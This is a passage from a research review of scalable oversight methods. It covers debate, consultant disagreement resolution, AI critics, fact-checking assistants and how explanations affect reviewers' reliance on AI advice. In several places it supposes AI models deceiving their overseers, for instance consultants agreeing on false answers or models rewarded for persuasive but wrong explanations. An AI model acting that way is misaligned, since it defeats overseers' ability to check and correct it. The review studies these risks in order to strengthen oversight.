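The estimate of 51.7% is also quite uncertain. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 Arena points apart, so a gap of 400 points lies outside the data. The researchers used just 20 questions from each of four datasets. For these estimates, they also assumed that all players were on the rising part of the curve, so the debate result doesn't show whether judges need a minimum level of ability.

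### Letting the experts agree

If a weak judge can't tell which debater is right, it may be better for the debaters to settle the question themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol based on human mediation. Two AI consultants begin with different answers. In each round they identify the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

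The method assumes that the judge is less capable than at least one consultant and that both consultants are honestly trying to find the answer. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a weak enough judge, the method does at least as well as debate, provided the consultants' confidence roughly matches how often they are right. In their model, a judge with no ability picks one of the two answers at random, so it gets 50% of debates right. Consultants who work together to find the answer can be right more often than that, however weak the judge is.

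The researchers collected 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of two consultants was initially right. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small model Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
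| Better consultant alone | 64.6% |

The new protocol beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. It helped most with the weakest judges, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 49.2% in debate, but a judge who picked at random between the two proposed answers would have scored 50%. On average, then, these judges could not tell which debater was right.

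This average combines very different results across tasks. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini was right in 64% and 69% of debates with the two pairs of consultants, while Gemma-3-4B was right in 50% and 47%. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. A judge good enough for one subject may therefore be systematically misled in another.

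Disagreement Resolution doesn't make the judge better at telling who is right. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases the researchers examined, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. More than a third of those answers were wrong. If the developer had known which consultant was stronger, it would have done slightly better by using that consultant's answers without a judge.

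*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) explains why a judge's high accuracy can be misleading. A judge who always believes a usually truthful model will be very accurate but provides no oversight. The paper proposes measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth, as log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>, where *p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the model gains about 0.29 by telling the truth. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the gain is zero.

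If a judge accepts almost every answer that two consultants agree on, the consultants have little reason to avoid agreeing on a false one. Jiang and colleagues did not test dishonest consultants, but they say their method and debate would be similarly vulnerable to them. Their method may help developers get better answers from models they already trust, but it does not replace debate when they don't trust the models.

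### A floor, a middle range or a steady decline?

The evidence best supports the view that debate helps when the judge is much less capable than the critic but can still use what the critic says. The upper limit on the judge's capability is fairly well established. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, debate made little difference in the Qwen experiment and lowered accuracy for Gemini Pro 1.5.

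The minimum capability a judge needs is less certain. Gemma 7B gained nothing from much stronger debaters, and Gemma-3-4B was close to chance on questions where GPT-4o-mini was not. These are better examples of a minimum than the failed code pairings, because the judges clearly had something to learn. However, Rahman and colleagues tested a small judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. It was more stable with debate than with a single consultant, and sometimes did better than when it answered alone. The minimum probably depends on whether the judge can check the points in dispute. For a person, that might mean following a short calculation, even without knowing the subject.

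Accuracy is less likely to fall steadily as the gap between judge and debaters widens, because the effect depends on whether the judge is weaker or the debaters are stronger. Weaker judges usually did worse. But when Kenton and colleagues kept the judge the same and used stronger debaters, the judge's accuracy rose slightly, and Engels and colleagues found that better debaters were no harder to judge. None of these debaters were trained to deceive the judge, so the results may not hold for systems that are.

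In a mixed group of overseers, the same critic could be very useful to some and useless to others. Suppose a critic correctly labels 85 of 100 AI-written ECG reports, while a student working alone labels 60 correctly and a cardiologist 84. The student could reach 85 just by copying the critic, without understanding the critiques. A developer could detect this copying by including some reports with deliberately wrong critiques. A student who copies will accept all of them, while a cardiologist who checks the trace should reject most.

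## Do AI critiques and rating assistants help strong and weak reviewers alike?

In a critique protocol, the critic is often another copy of the model that produced the output, and the reviewer decides which criticisms to accept before rating the output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states the underlying assumption that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding it. A rating assistant takes over more of the reviewer's work by looking up facts, quoting sources or giving its own verdict.

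### How critiques fail

AI critics can miss flaws. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro repaired after a checker found a major error. In three more reviews, ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but the checker then found another error that invalidated the proof.

The critic can also report a flaw that isn't there. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts checked 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs, and three were false alarms. The judge had compared the proofs with a more extensive human proof and wrongly treated the omission of an extra case as a mistake.

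Even a correct critique doesn't help if the reviewer can't assess it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a proof-checking system that flagged a matrix norm (a measure of a matrix's size) in one student's proof as an undefined operation. The student was sure it was defined, searched online and stopped reading at "Yes, you can". The student read further only after another error message, found that the answer referred to particular kinds of norm, and accepted the correction.

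A reviewer's skill matters most for assessing a correct critique, because an explanation that is enough for an expert may not be enough for someone who knows less. Skill also helps reviewers reject flaws the critic invented. It protects less reliably against flaws the critic misses, since an expert may miss those too.

Suppose an AI critic objects to 20 ECG reports, and 15 of the objections are correct. A cardiologist who checks the traces could accept those 15 and reject the other five. A student who can't tell the good objections from the bad does best by accepting all 20, which means marking five sound reports as wrong.

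Assessing critiques takes even experts a long time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals, about nine and a half minutes each. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, an AI reviewer running on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The best AI critics may therefore find more than human reviewers do, but specialists still had to establish which of their criticisms were sound.

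### The first trials

Saunders and colleagues asked human labellers to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Labellers found this flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without them. They did not seem to accept everything the critic suggested, because the people who wrote the summaries considered 71% of the labellers' criticisms valid with help and 73% without. However, the labellers could read the original text, so they probably lacked time and attention more than knowledge.

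In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to a real expertise gap. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in code. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, and they reported a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

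CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, but also to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library. CriticGPT also invented more bugs. When contractors edited its critiques, their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering out false claims, which requires enough knowledge to recognise them.

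When contractors in the trial compared critiques, they could see a description of the known bug. This made the comparison easier than it would be in practice, because a reviewer of a new output has no such description. McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would otherwise struggle to check obscure claims, and found that contractors agreed with one another less without the description.

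### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a rating assistant on reviewers whose skill improved over time. The reviewers judged whether 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users were factually accurate. Trained fact-checkers provided the answer key, with three rating each sentence.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It divided a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rated the sentence accurate, its confidence was 61%.

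The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, while individual raters without help were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. The AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences, so these raters had little room to improve on it there.

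Routing cases by confidence works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people are more accurate than the AI when its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so 89.3% may be slightly too high. But routing also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the improvement did not depend on that exact threshold.

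The best threshold presumably depends on who is rating. A specialist who is right on 95% of all sentences should rate many more than 280 of them. If a rater is right on only 55% of the uncertain sentences, the AI's ratings should be kept even for those.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of about 72 raters, one without help and nine with different displays. The displays could include search results, selected quotations, the AI's reasoning, its judgements and its confidence. The results for three groups show the main pattern:

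| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Search results with quotations were the only display that clearly improved accuracy (*p* = 0.023). This is moderate evidence, because if none of the nine displays worked, at least one would still look this good by chance about a fifth of the time. The last two columns show that quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and judgements helped more when the verdict was right, but did a lot of harm when it was wrong.

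The harm came from raters relying too much on the AI. Compared with the group without help, raters who saw the full display made about half as many mistakes where the AI was right, but they also gave about a quarter fewer correct answers where it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on nearly 40% of these sentences, the losses cancelled out most of the gains. The AI's reasoning was also more likely to be faulty on these sentences than on those where it was confident. A quotation can be genuine and relevant even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see only the quotation have to draw their own.

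Raters over-relied when the overall verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score. When they saw the verdict alone, over-reliance was close to statistically significant but did not reach the threshold.

Raters over-relied on the AI even when they were paid for accuracy. In a further test, they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and judgements still did significantly worse than raters without help. Lack of effort therefore probably doesn't fully explain the over-reliance in this task.

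One display imitated a very short debate. Raters saw two complete AI outputs, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9% of the time. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of raters without help, whether or not the AI's usual verdict was correct. Opposing verdicts gave raters no single answer to copy, which may explain why they did not over-rely on the AI. They also did not benefit from the better argument, and may have ignored both. This was a weak test of debate because the display contained twice as much text as the next longest one, the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides, and neither side replied to the other.

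### When practice removed the benefit

The researchers repeated the experiment with quotations and search results to see how such evidence could improve routing, this time collecting enough ratings for majority votes. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. Using these majority votes for the uncertain sentences and the AI for the rest gave overall accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with the original unaided raters.

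Part of that improvement may have come from practice. Everyone who had taken part before could join the repeat, while the comparison ratings came from the start of the project. The researchers acknowledge this, and a third wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered.

By the third wave, the raters had gained more fact-checking experience from this project and from work for other teams. Without help, individuals were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right on 74.1%, almost as high as the 75.1% for raters with evidence in the repeat. Quotations and search results no longer significantly improved accuracy. The most leading display, which added reasoning, judgements and a confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

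Routing, or dividing the work between practised raters and the AI by confidence, remained useful after help with individual sentences had stopped being useful. Together, the raters and the AI reached 90.3% without any display, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the most leading display.

A simple calculation shows why the same display can help weaker raters and harm stronger ones. Suppose that showing the AI's reasoning and judgements always corrects 51% of a rater's mistakes where the AI is right and spoils 27% of the rater's correct answers where it is wrong, the rates implied by the earlier experiment. Suppose also that the rater is equally accurate on both kinds of sentence. With the AI right on 60.5% of the sentences, the display changes the rater's accuracy as follows:

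| Rater's accuracy without help | Change with the display |
|---|---|
| 60% | +6 points |
| 75% | about 0 |
| 90% | −6 points |

A stronger rater has fewer mistakes for an AI assistant to correct and more correct answers to lose by following its wrong verdicts. Specialists may be better at resisting wrong verdicts, which would reduce their losses, but they need to resist them much more often than novices do just to avoid becoming less accurate overall.

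The third wave is an imperfect comparison of novices with experts because Jain and colleagues did not randomly assign people to gain experience, and the less able raters may have left the pool. Practice at checking facts online also differs from years of medical or legal training. Still, the AI assistant and the sentences stayed the same while the raters improved, so the results give good reason to doubt that help tested on one group will suit a more skilled one.

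### Checking an AI system's answer

Recchia and colleagues tested other simple forms of help on people who mostly lacked the relevant knowledge. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In both studies the AI system was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

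In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%. Telling people about a possible bonus for good questioning also made no difference.

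The arguments did improve accuracy on questions where the model's original answer was wrong, and people who had read them moved less towards that answer. This finding was exploratory, but it fits the idea that seeing both sides reduces over-reliance. Some participants also questioned the model well. In 40 of the 72 conversations where participants reached the right answer after the model gave a wrong one, they drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. But in another 20, the model simply switched to the right answer during the chat.

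The second study allowed far more effort. It paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

The suggestions did not help. People who received them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who did not. In the first of two waves of participants, the suggestions made people slightly less accurate. They also made people less willing to accept GPT-4's right answers but no more sceptical of its wrong ones.

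Many of the suggestions were poor. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to assess those for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly. On average, the specialists thought only 39%, or two or three out of six, would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A specialist might have ignored the others, but someone who didn't know the subject had to spend time finding out which ones mattered.

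Some participants also treated finding no contradictory evidence as confirmation. For example, one found nothing that specifically disputed GPT-4's answer to a medical question and concluded that the answer must be right. This is reasonable for someone who would recognise contradictory evidence, but a non-expert may read a fact that disproves the answer without realising it.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as in the main study, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with four to six in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of the 106.

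One explanation is that GPT-4's answers pulled everyone towards its own accuracy of 75%, helping weak researchers and harming strong ones. If so, an average would hide the loss of accuracy among the best reviewers. The group also had only ten people, who were not randomly assigned to it, so two unusually good researchers may have joined by chance. Self-reported experience of medicine, law or invented languages did not predict better performance in the main study, but a yes-or-no answer about experience is a crude measure of skill. Recchia and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate.

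### Novice and experienced programmers

Code review seems well suited to comparing reviewers directly, because programmers vary widely in experience and researchers can plant bugs. The available evidence is less direct. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers with less than five years' experience rated finding and fixing bugs half a point higher with AI than without it, while more experienced programmers reported no such benefit. These ratings are opinions about AI tools in general, and a novice who accepts false bug reports may feel as well supported as one who accepts true ones.

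Expertise doesn't necessarily stop programmers from being swayed by how an AI system presents its work. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written code for a problem. Programmers used more of the code when it came with explanatory comments, regardless of their expertise. However, the comments explained the code rather than critiquing it, so the finding may not apply to AI critiques.

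A critique can also draw a reviewer's attention away from flaws the critic missed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs, and those who started from an automated review mostly commented on the places it had flagged, while those working alone commented on much more varied places. This may harm experienced reviewers more than novices, because experienced reviewers are more likely to find the missed flaws when working alone.

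*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every internal code change at OpenAI and receives positive reactions from developers more than 80% of the time. Trębacz also warns that developers may over-rely on it. Positive reactions show that developers liked the comments, but not that they could have recognised a wrong comment or would have found a bug the AI missed.

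### Fitting the help to the reviewer

A developer can adjust how much a critic reports. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. They built a search method that can produce longer or shorter critiques, but did not know which balance between real and invented bugs would be best for human reviewers. The best balance probably depends on how well the reviewer can recognise an invented bug.

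Suppose some code contains 100 real bugs. A long critique lists 90 of them and 60 invented ones, while a short critique lists 70 real bugs and ten invented ones. A novice accepts everything, and a specialist accepts all the real bugs and a tenth of the invented ones. If neither finds any other bugs, the novice makes 70 errors with the long critique (ten missed bugs and 60 false ones) and 40 with the short one. The specialist makes 16 errors with the long critique and 31 with the short one. The novice should therefore get the short critique and the specialist the long one.

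Reviewers who can't assess a critique might also benefit from a critique of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that further rounds of criticism can shift people's attention from specific details to general principles that are easier to judge. If one critic says an ECG report misreads a trace, another might point out that the first looked at the wrong lead, which a student can check. But if the critics disagree about whether a curve has the shape typical of pericarditis, the student may find another critique as hard to judge as the first.

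The fact-checking results suggest showing novices quotations and sources rather than verdicts when the AI is unsure. When the AI is reliably right, the developer may do better to use its verdict directly than to ask a novice to approve it. It may be safer to ask specialists for their own verdict before showing them any AI help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide first reduced over-reliance. The developer can also compare a specialist's verdicts before and after the AI's help to see whether it improved them.

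Developers should also keep some reviewers working without help, because the right kind of assistance can change as people improve. In the third wave, raters who used quotations and search results were more accurate than the unaided raters had been at the start. Only a comparison with a new unaided group showed that the assistant was no longer responsible for the higher accuracy.

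## Do explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad?

When Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers an AI's reasoning and judgements, the fact-checkers did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. An AI system can write reasons for a wrong answer as well as for a right one, so explanations improve oversight only if they raise acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice.

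### The discrimination test

Discrimination is the difference between how often a person accepts right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose an AI system advises a student who is choosing between two diagnoses for each of many ECGs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the student sees | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Difference | Student's accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | If it is right 50% of the time |
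|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 62% | 65% |
| Diagnosis and a persuasive explanation | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 68% | 65% |
| Diagnosis and an informative explanation | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 72% | 75% |

The persuasive explanation makes the student six points more accurate when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only because the student agrees more often with a system that is usually right. If the AI is right half the time, the gain disappears. If it is right only 20% of the time, the same explanation lowers the student's accuracy from 68% to 62%. Overseers most need help in this last case, since a model that is trying to deceive them may be wrong on exactly the questions that matter.

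The difference also matters in training. If a model is rewarded each time the student accepts its answer, then without an explanation it gets 30 more rewards for 100 right answers than for 100 wrong ones. The persuasive explanation doesn't change that gap, but the informative one raises it to 50.

Studies that use only correct advice, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, can't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

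### Tutors and non-tutors

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) provide enough detail in *AI Knows Best?* to apply the test to people with different backgrounds. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by naming the student's effort instead of just writing "good job". GPT-4's verdicts were right on 16 of every 20 items. Participants saw no verdict, the verdict alone, or the verdict with written reasons, highlighted words or both.

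| What participants saw | Tutors, AI right | Tutors, AI wrong | Non-tutors, AI right | Non-tutors, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 75% | 52% | 78% | 54% |
| Verdict | 79% | 66% | 87% | 76% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 84% | 75% | 89% | 80% |

(Share of answers that matched the AI's verdict. In the first row, participants could not see it.)

There was no sign that written reasons helped tutors or non-tutors tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The reasons raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by nine points among tutors and four among non-tutors, and acceptance of right verdicts by five and two. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per display, so it isn't certain that the reasons made discrimination worse. Showing the AI's verdict reduced discrimination more than adding reasons did. Without the verdict, participants' answers matched the AI's 23 or 24 points more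 often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. Showing the verdict cut that difference to 13 points for tutors and 11 for non-tutors, and adding reasons cut it to nine for both. Highlighting words had no significant effect on acceptance of right or wrong verdicts.

Tutors accepted less of the AI's advice, both good and bad. Because the AI was usually right, this made them less accurate overall (71% against 75%). If the AI had been right only half the time and everyone had accepted its verdicts without explanations at the same rates, tutors would have been slightly more accurate (57% against 56%).

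The study is a poor test of expertise, however. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the others, and both groups had just read the same guidelines on effective praise. Participants also spent only about 10 to 12 seconds on each item when the advice came with reasons, too little time for many of them to have checked those reasons carefully.

### Can experts check an explanation against what they know?

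Explanations might still help people who know enough to check them, just as a cardiologist can check a debater's claim about ST segments.

A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had to decide why patients were in respiratory failure. An AI model estimated how likely each of three diseases was. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. For some patients, the researchers substituted a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmap could then reveal the fault by highlighting something irrelevant, such as an old person's low bone density.

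Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 lost points, which could be due to chance. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, they could have recovered about seven.

These clinicians presumably knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. But Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, says that a clinician also has to understand what the explanation means. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output, but not how they influenced it. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the ribs might reasonably suppose that the model was using the lung behind them.

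More specialised readers did not gain much from highlighted images either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the areas behind its prediction. Adding the highlighting did not improve accuracy significantly. Neurosurgeons can already check a prediction against the scan, so they may have learned little from the highlighting.

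*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament that provides better evidence of checking. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI systems to work with in each round. On questions where they could consult the AI, teams first agreed on their own answer, then saw each system's answer, confidence and explanation before deciding on a final answer. Teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 82% afterwards. At least one of their two AI systems was right on 78% of questions, so the teams did slightly better than if they had always picked the better AI answer.

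One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams to see what they relied on when they revised an answer and the two AI systems disagreed. In the 307 cases where a right answer was available, teams relied on their own knowledge 75% of the time and were right in 91% of those cases. They relied on an AI's explanation 10% of the time and were right in 83% of those cases. The few choices based on the AI's stated confidence were right only 55% of the time. Teams probably used their own knowledge on questions that suited them, so the comparison may overstate how reliable it was, but it still seems to have been a much better guide than the AI's stated confidence.

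### Do novices take fluency as a sign of quality?

A person who can't check an explanation may judge it by how it reads. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Experienced people also rely on surface features. Gor and colleagues tested which of 57 features of the AI explanations in the quiz tournament predicted that an answer was right, and which predicted that players would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer, but players favored explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. The only feature that ranked near the top for both was whether the explanation tied its answer to specific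 evidence in the question. Explanations that cited particular clues also helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience since residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Nobody saw the model's answers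 without the passages, so the study can't show how much the passages contributed to the improvement.

The cases where physician and model disagreed are more informative:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

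When a citation seemed supportive, physicians were 43 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice and 57 points more likely to abandon a correct answer. Their ratings were somewhat informative, because they judged a citation supportive in 71% of the cases where the model could correct them and in 48% of those where it could mislead them. But a passage can't really establish a wrong answer, so 48% is a high rate of false positives. A passage may be about the right disease or drug and still lack the fact that decides the question.

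The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing the model's answer. Some may have found the answer convincing first and then overrated the passage's support for it. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Even so, those figures suggest why Jain and colleagues' quotations may have been safer, since they were shown without a verdict, while the physicians in this study already knew what the passages were supposed to prove.

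### Do experts ignore good explanations?

The opposite worry is that experts dismiss an AI's reasons along with its advice. In an online experiment, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf found that people who knew more about the subject trusted an AI adviser less (*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, 2022). They concluded that explanations are vital for expert users and may be overrated for those with little expertise.

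In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), explanations seemed to help non-specialists more than specialists, but the difference was only about two percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The study gave 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine a series of chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the relevant area. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.4 among radiologists, which was not. Radiologists had little room to improve, since those who saw arrows on advice labelled as coming from an AI were already right 95% of the time. The arrows did seem to help radiologists on the hardest case.

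The advice in that experiment was always correct, and a physician's diagnosis counted as accurate if it agreed with the advice. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the arrows helped non-radiologists see the abnormality or only made the advice more convincing.

Whether people discount advice may depend on how expert they think they are. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several poor ones. When the AI adviser gave advice, it recommended a good option and explained the financial principles behind it. It advised one group on every decision but withheld advice from the other on two of the first six. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, where everyone received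 advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highest (top 30%) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Withholding some advice made self-described experts more willing to accept the rest. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but that change could be due to chance. The pattern disappeared when the researchers sorted participants by how accurate they were, so it seems to depend on how people rate their own expertise rather than on their skill.

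Self-described experts apparently tired of constant advice. When the AI always advised them, their acceptance of help with wrong answers fell from 57% to 41% over the session. It did not fall in the group from which the AI sometimes withheld advice. That group also reported less mental effort, but this accounted for only about two of the 15 points. Where the AI withheld advice from the second group, it recommended that the first group switch to the other good option, but the researchers found no evidence that this extra disagreement explained the result.

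The adviser in Wolczynski and colleagues' study never made a mistake, so the study measured how willing people were to listen, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. A self-described expert who becomes more receptive might also accept more wrong advice. Some refusals were also harmless, because a participant who had already chosen one of two good options gained nothing by switching to the other.

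In the quiz tournament, where some of the advice was wrong, stronger teams tended to reject too much right advice, while weaker teams accepted too much wrong advice. Teams of middling strength had the best balance, although with only nine teams this is a loose pattern. Confidence mattered more clearly, with teams that were confident in a wrong answer failing to adopt an available right one 17% of the time, compared with 1% for teams that were unsure. Teams did worst when one AI partner agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one, failing to switch in 20 of 31 cases.

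People with less skill can also waste good advice. In *When expert advice fails to reduce the productivity gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) let tournament chess players revise their evaluations of positions after seeing a stronger or weaker adviser's answer without an explanation. Good advice did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players, though it could have.

### When an explanation is likely to help

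The evidence that plausible explanations lead people to accept more wrong advice is stronger than the evidence that they help people tell good advice from bad. This effect also appeared in trained tutors and experienced dermatologists, though it is often described as a weakness of novices. Self-described experts do seem to discount advice more, which makes them less accurate when the AI is reliable but helps them avoid its mistakes when it isn't. People can become more accepting or more skeptical of advice in these ways without evaluating the explanation.

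Expertise seems to help people check explanations, but mainly when an explanation makes a specific claim that they can compare with something the AI did not supply, such as a clue in a quiz question or the leads of an ECG. A student can count raised segments on an ECG but can't judge their shape, and so has to go by how convincing an explanation of the shape sounds, as in a debate. A heatmap may be hard even for a cardiologist to check because it doesn't state a claim.

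Explanations may also work better if they show people where their reasoning differs from the AI's. Koch cites research by von Zahn and colleagues in which such explanations helped people better judge what they knew and decide when to delegate to the AI. Experience with a particular system may help too. When their AI partners disagreed with each other, teams picked the right AI answer 27% of the time at the start of the quiz tournament and 75% by the end. But players could see how their AI partners had performed in earlier rounds, whereas overseers of advanced AI will often not find out who was right.

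A developer could test explanations on its own judges by planting known errors in the advice and showing the explanations to a random half of the judges at each skill level. It would then measure how much more often judges accept right advice than wrong advice, and compare that gap with and without explanations. Detecting a rise in the gap from 30 points to 50, as in the invented ECG example, would take about 640 independent verdicts at each level, split equally between right and wrong advice. Detecting a ten-point rise would take about 2,700.

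## What do medical studies show about AI advice to novices, generalists and specialists?

Medicine has the largest body of experiments on how people with different levels of certified skill use AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. In nine of them, AI advice improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree. It helped non-experts more in six and experts more in two.

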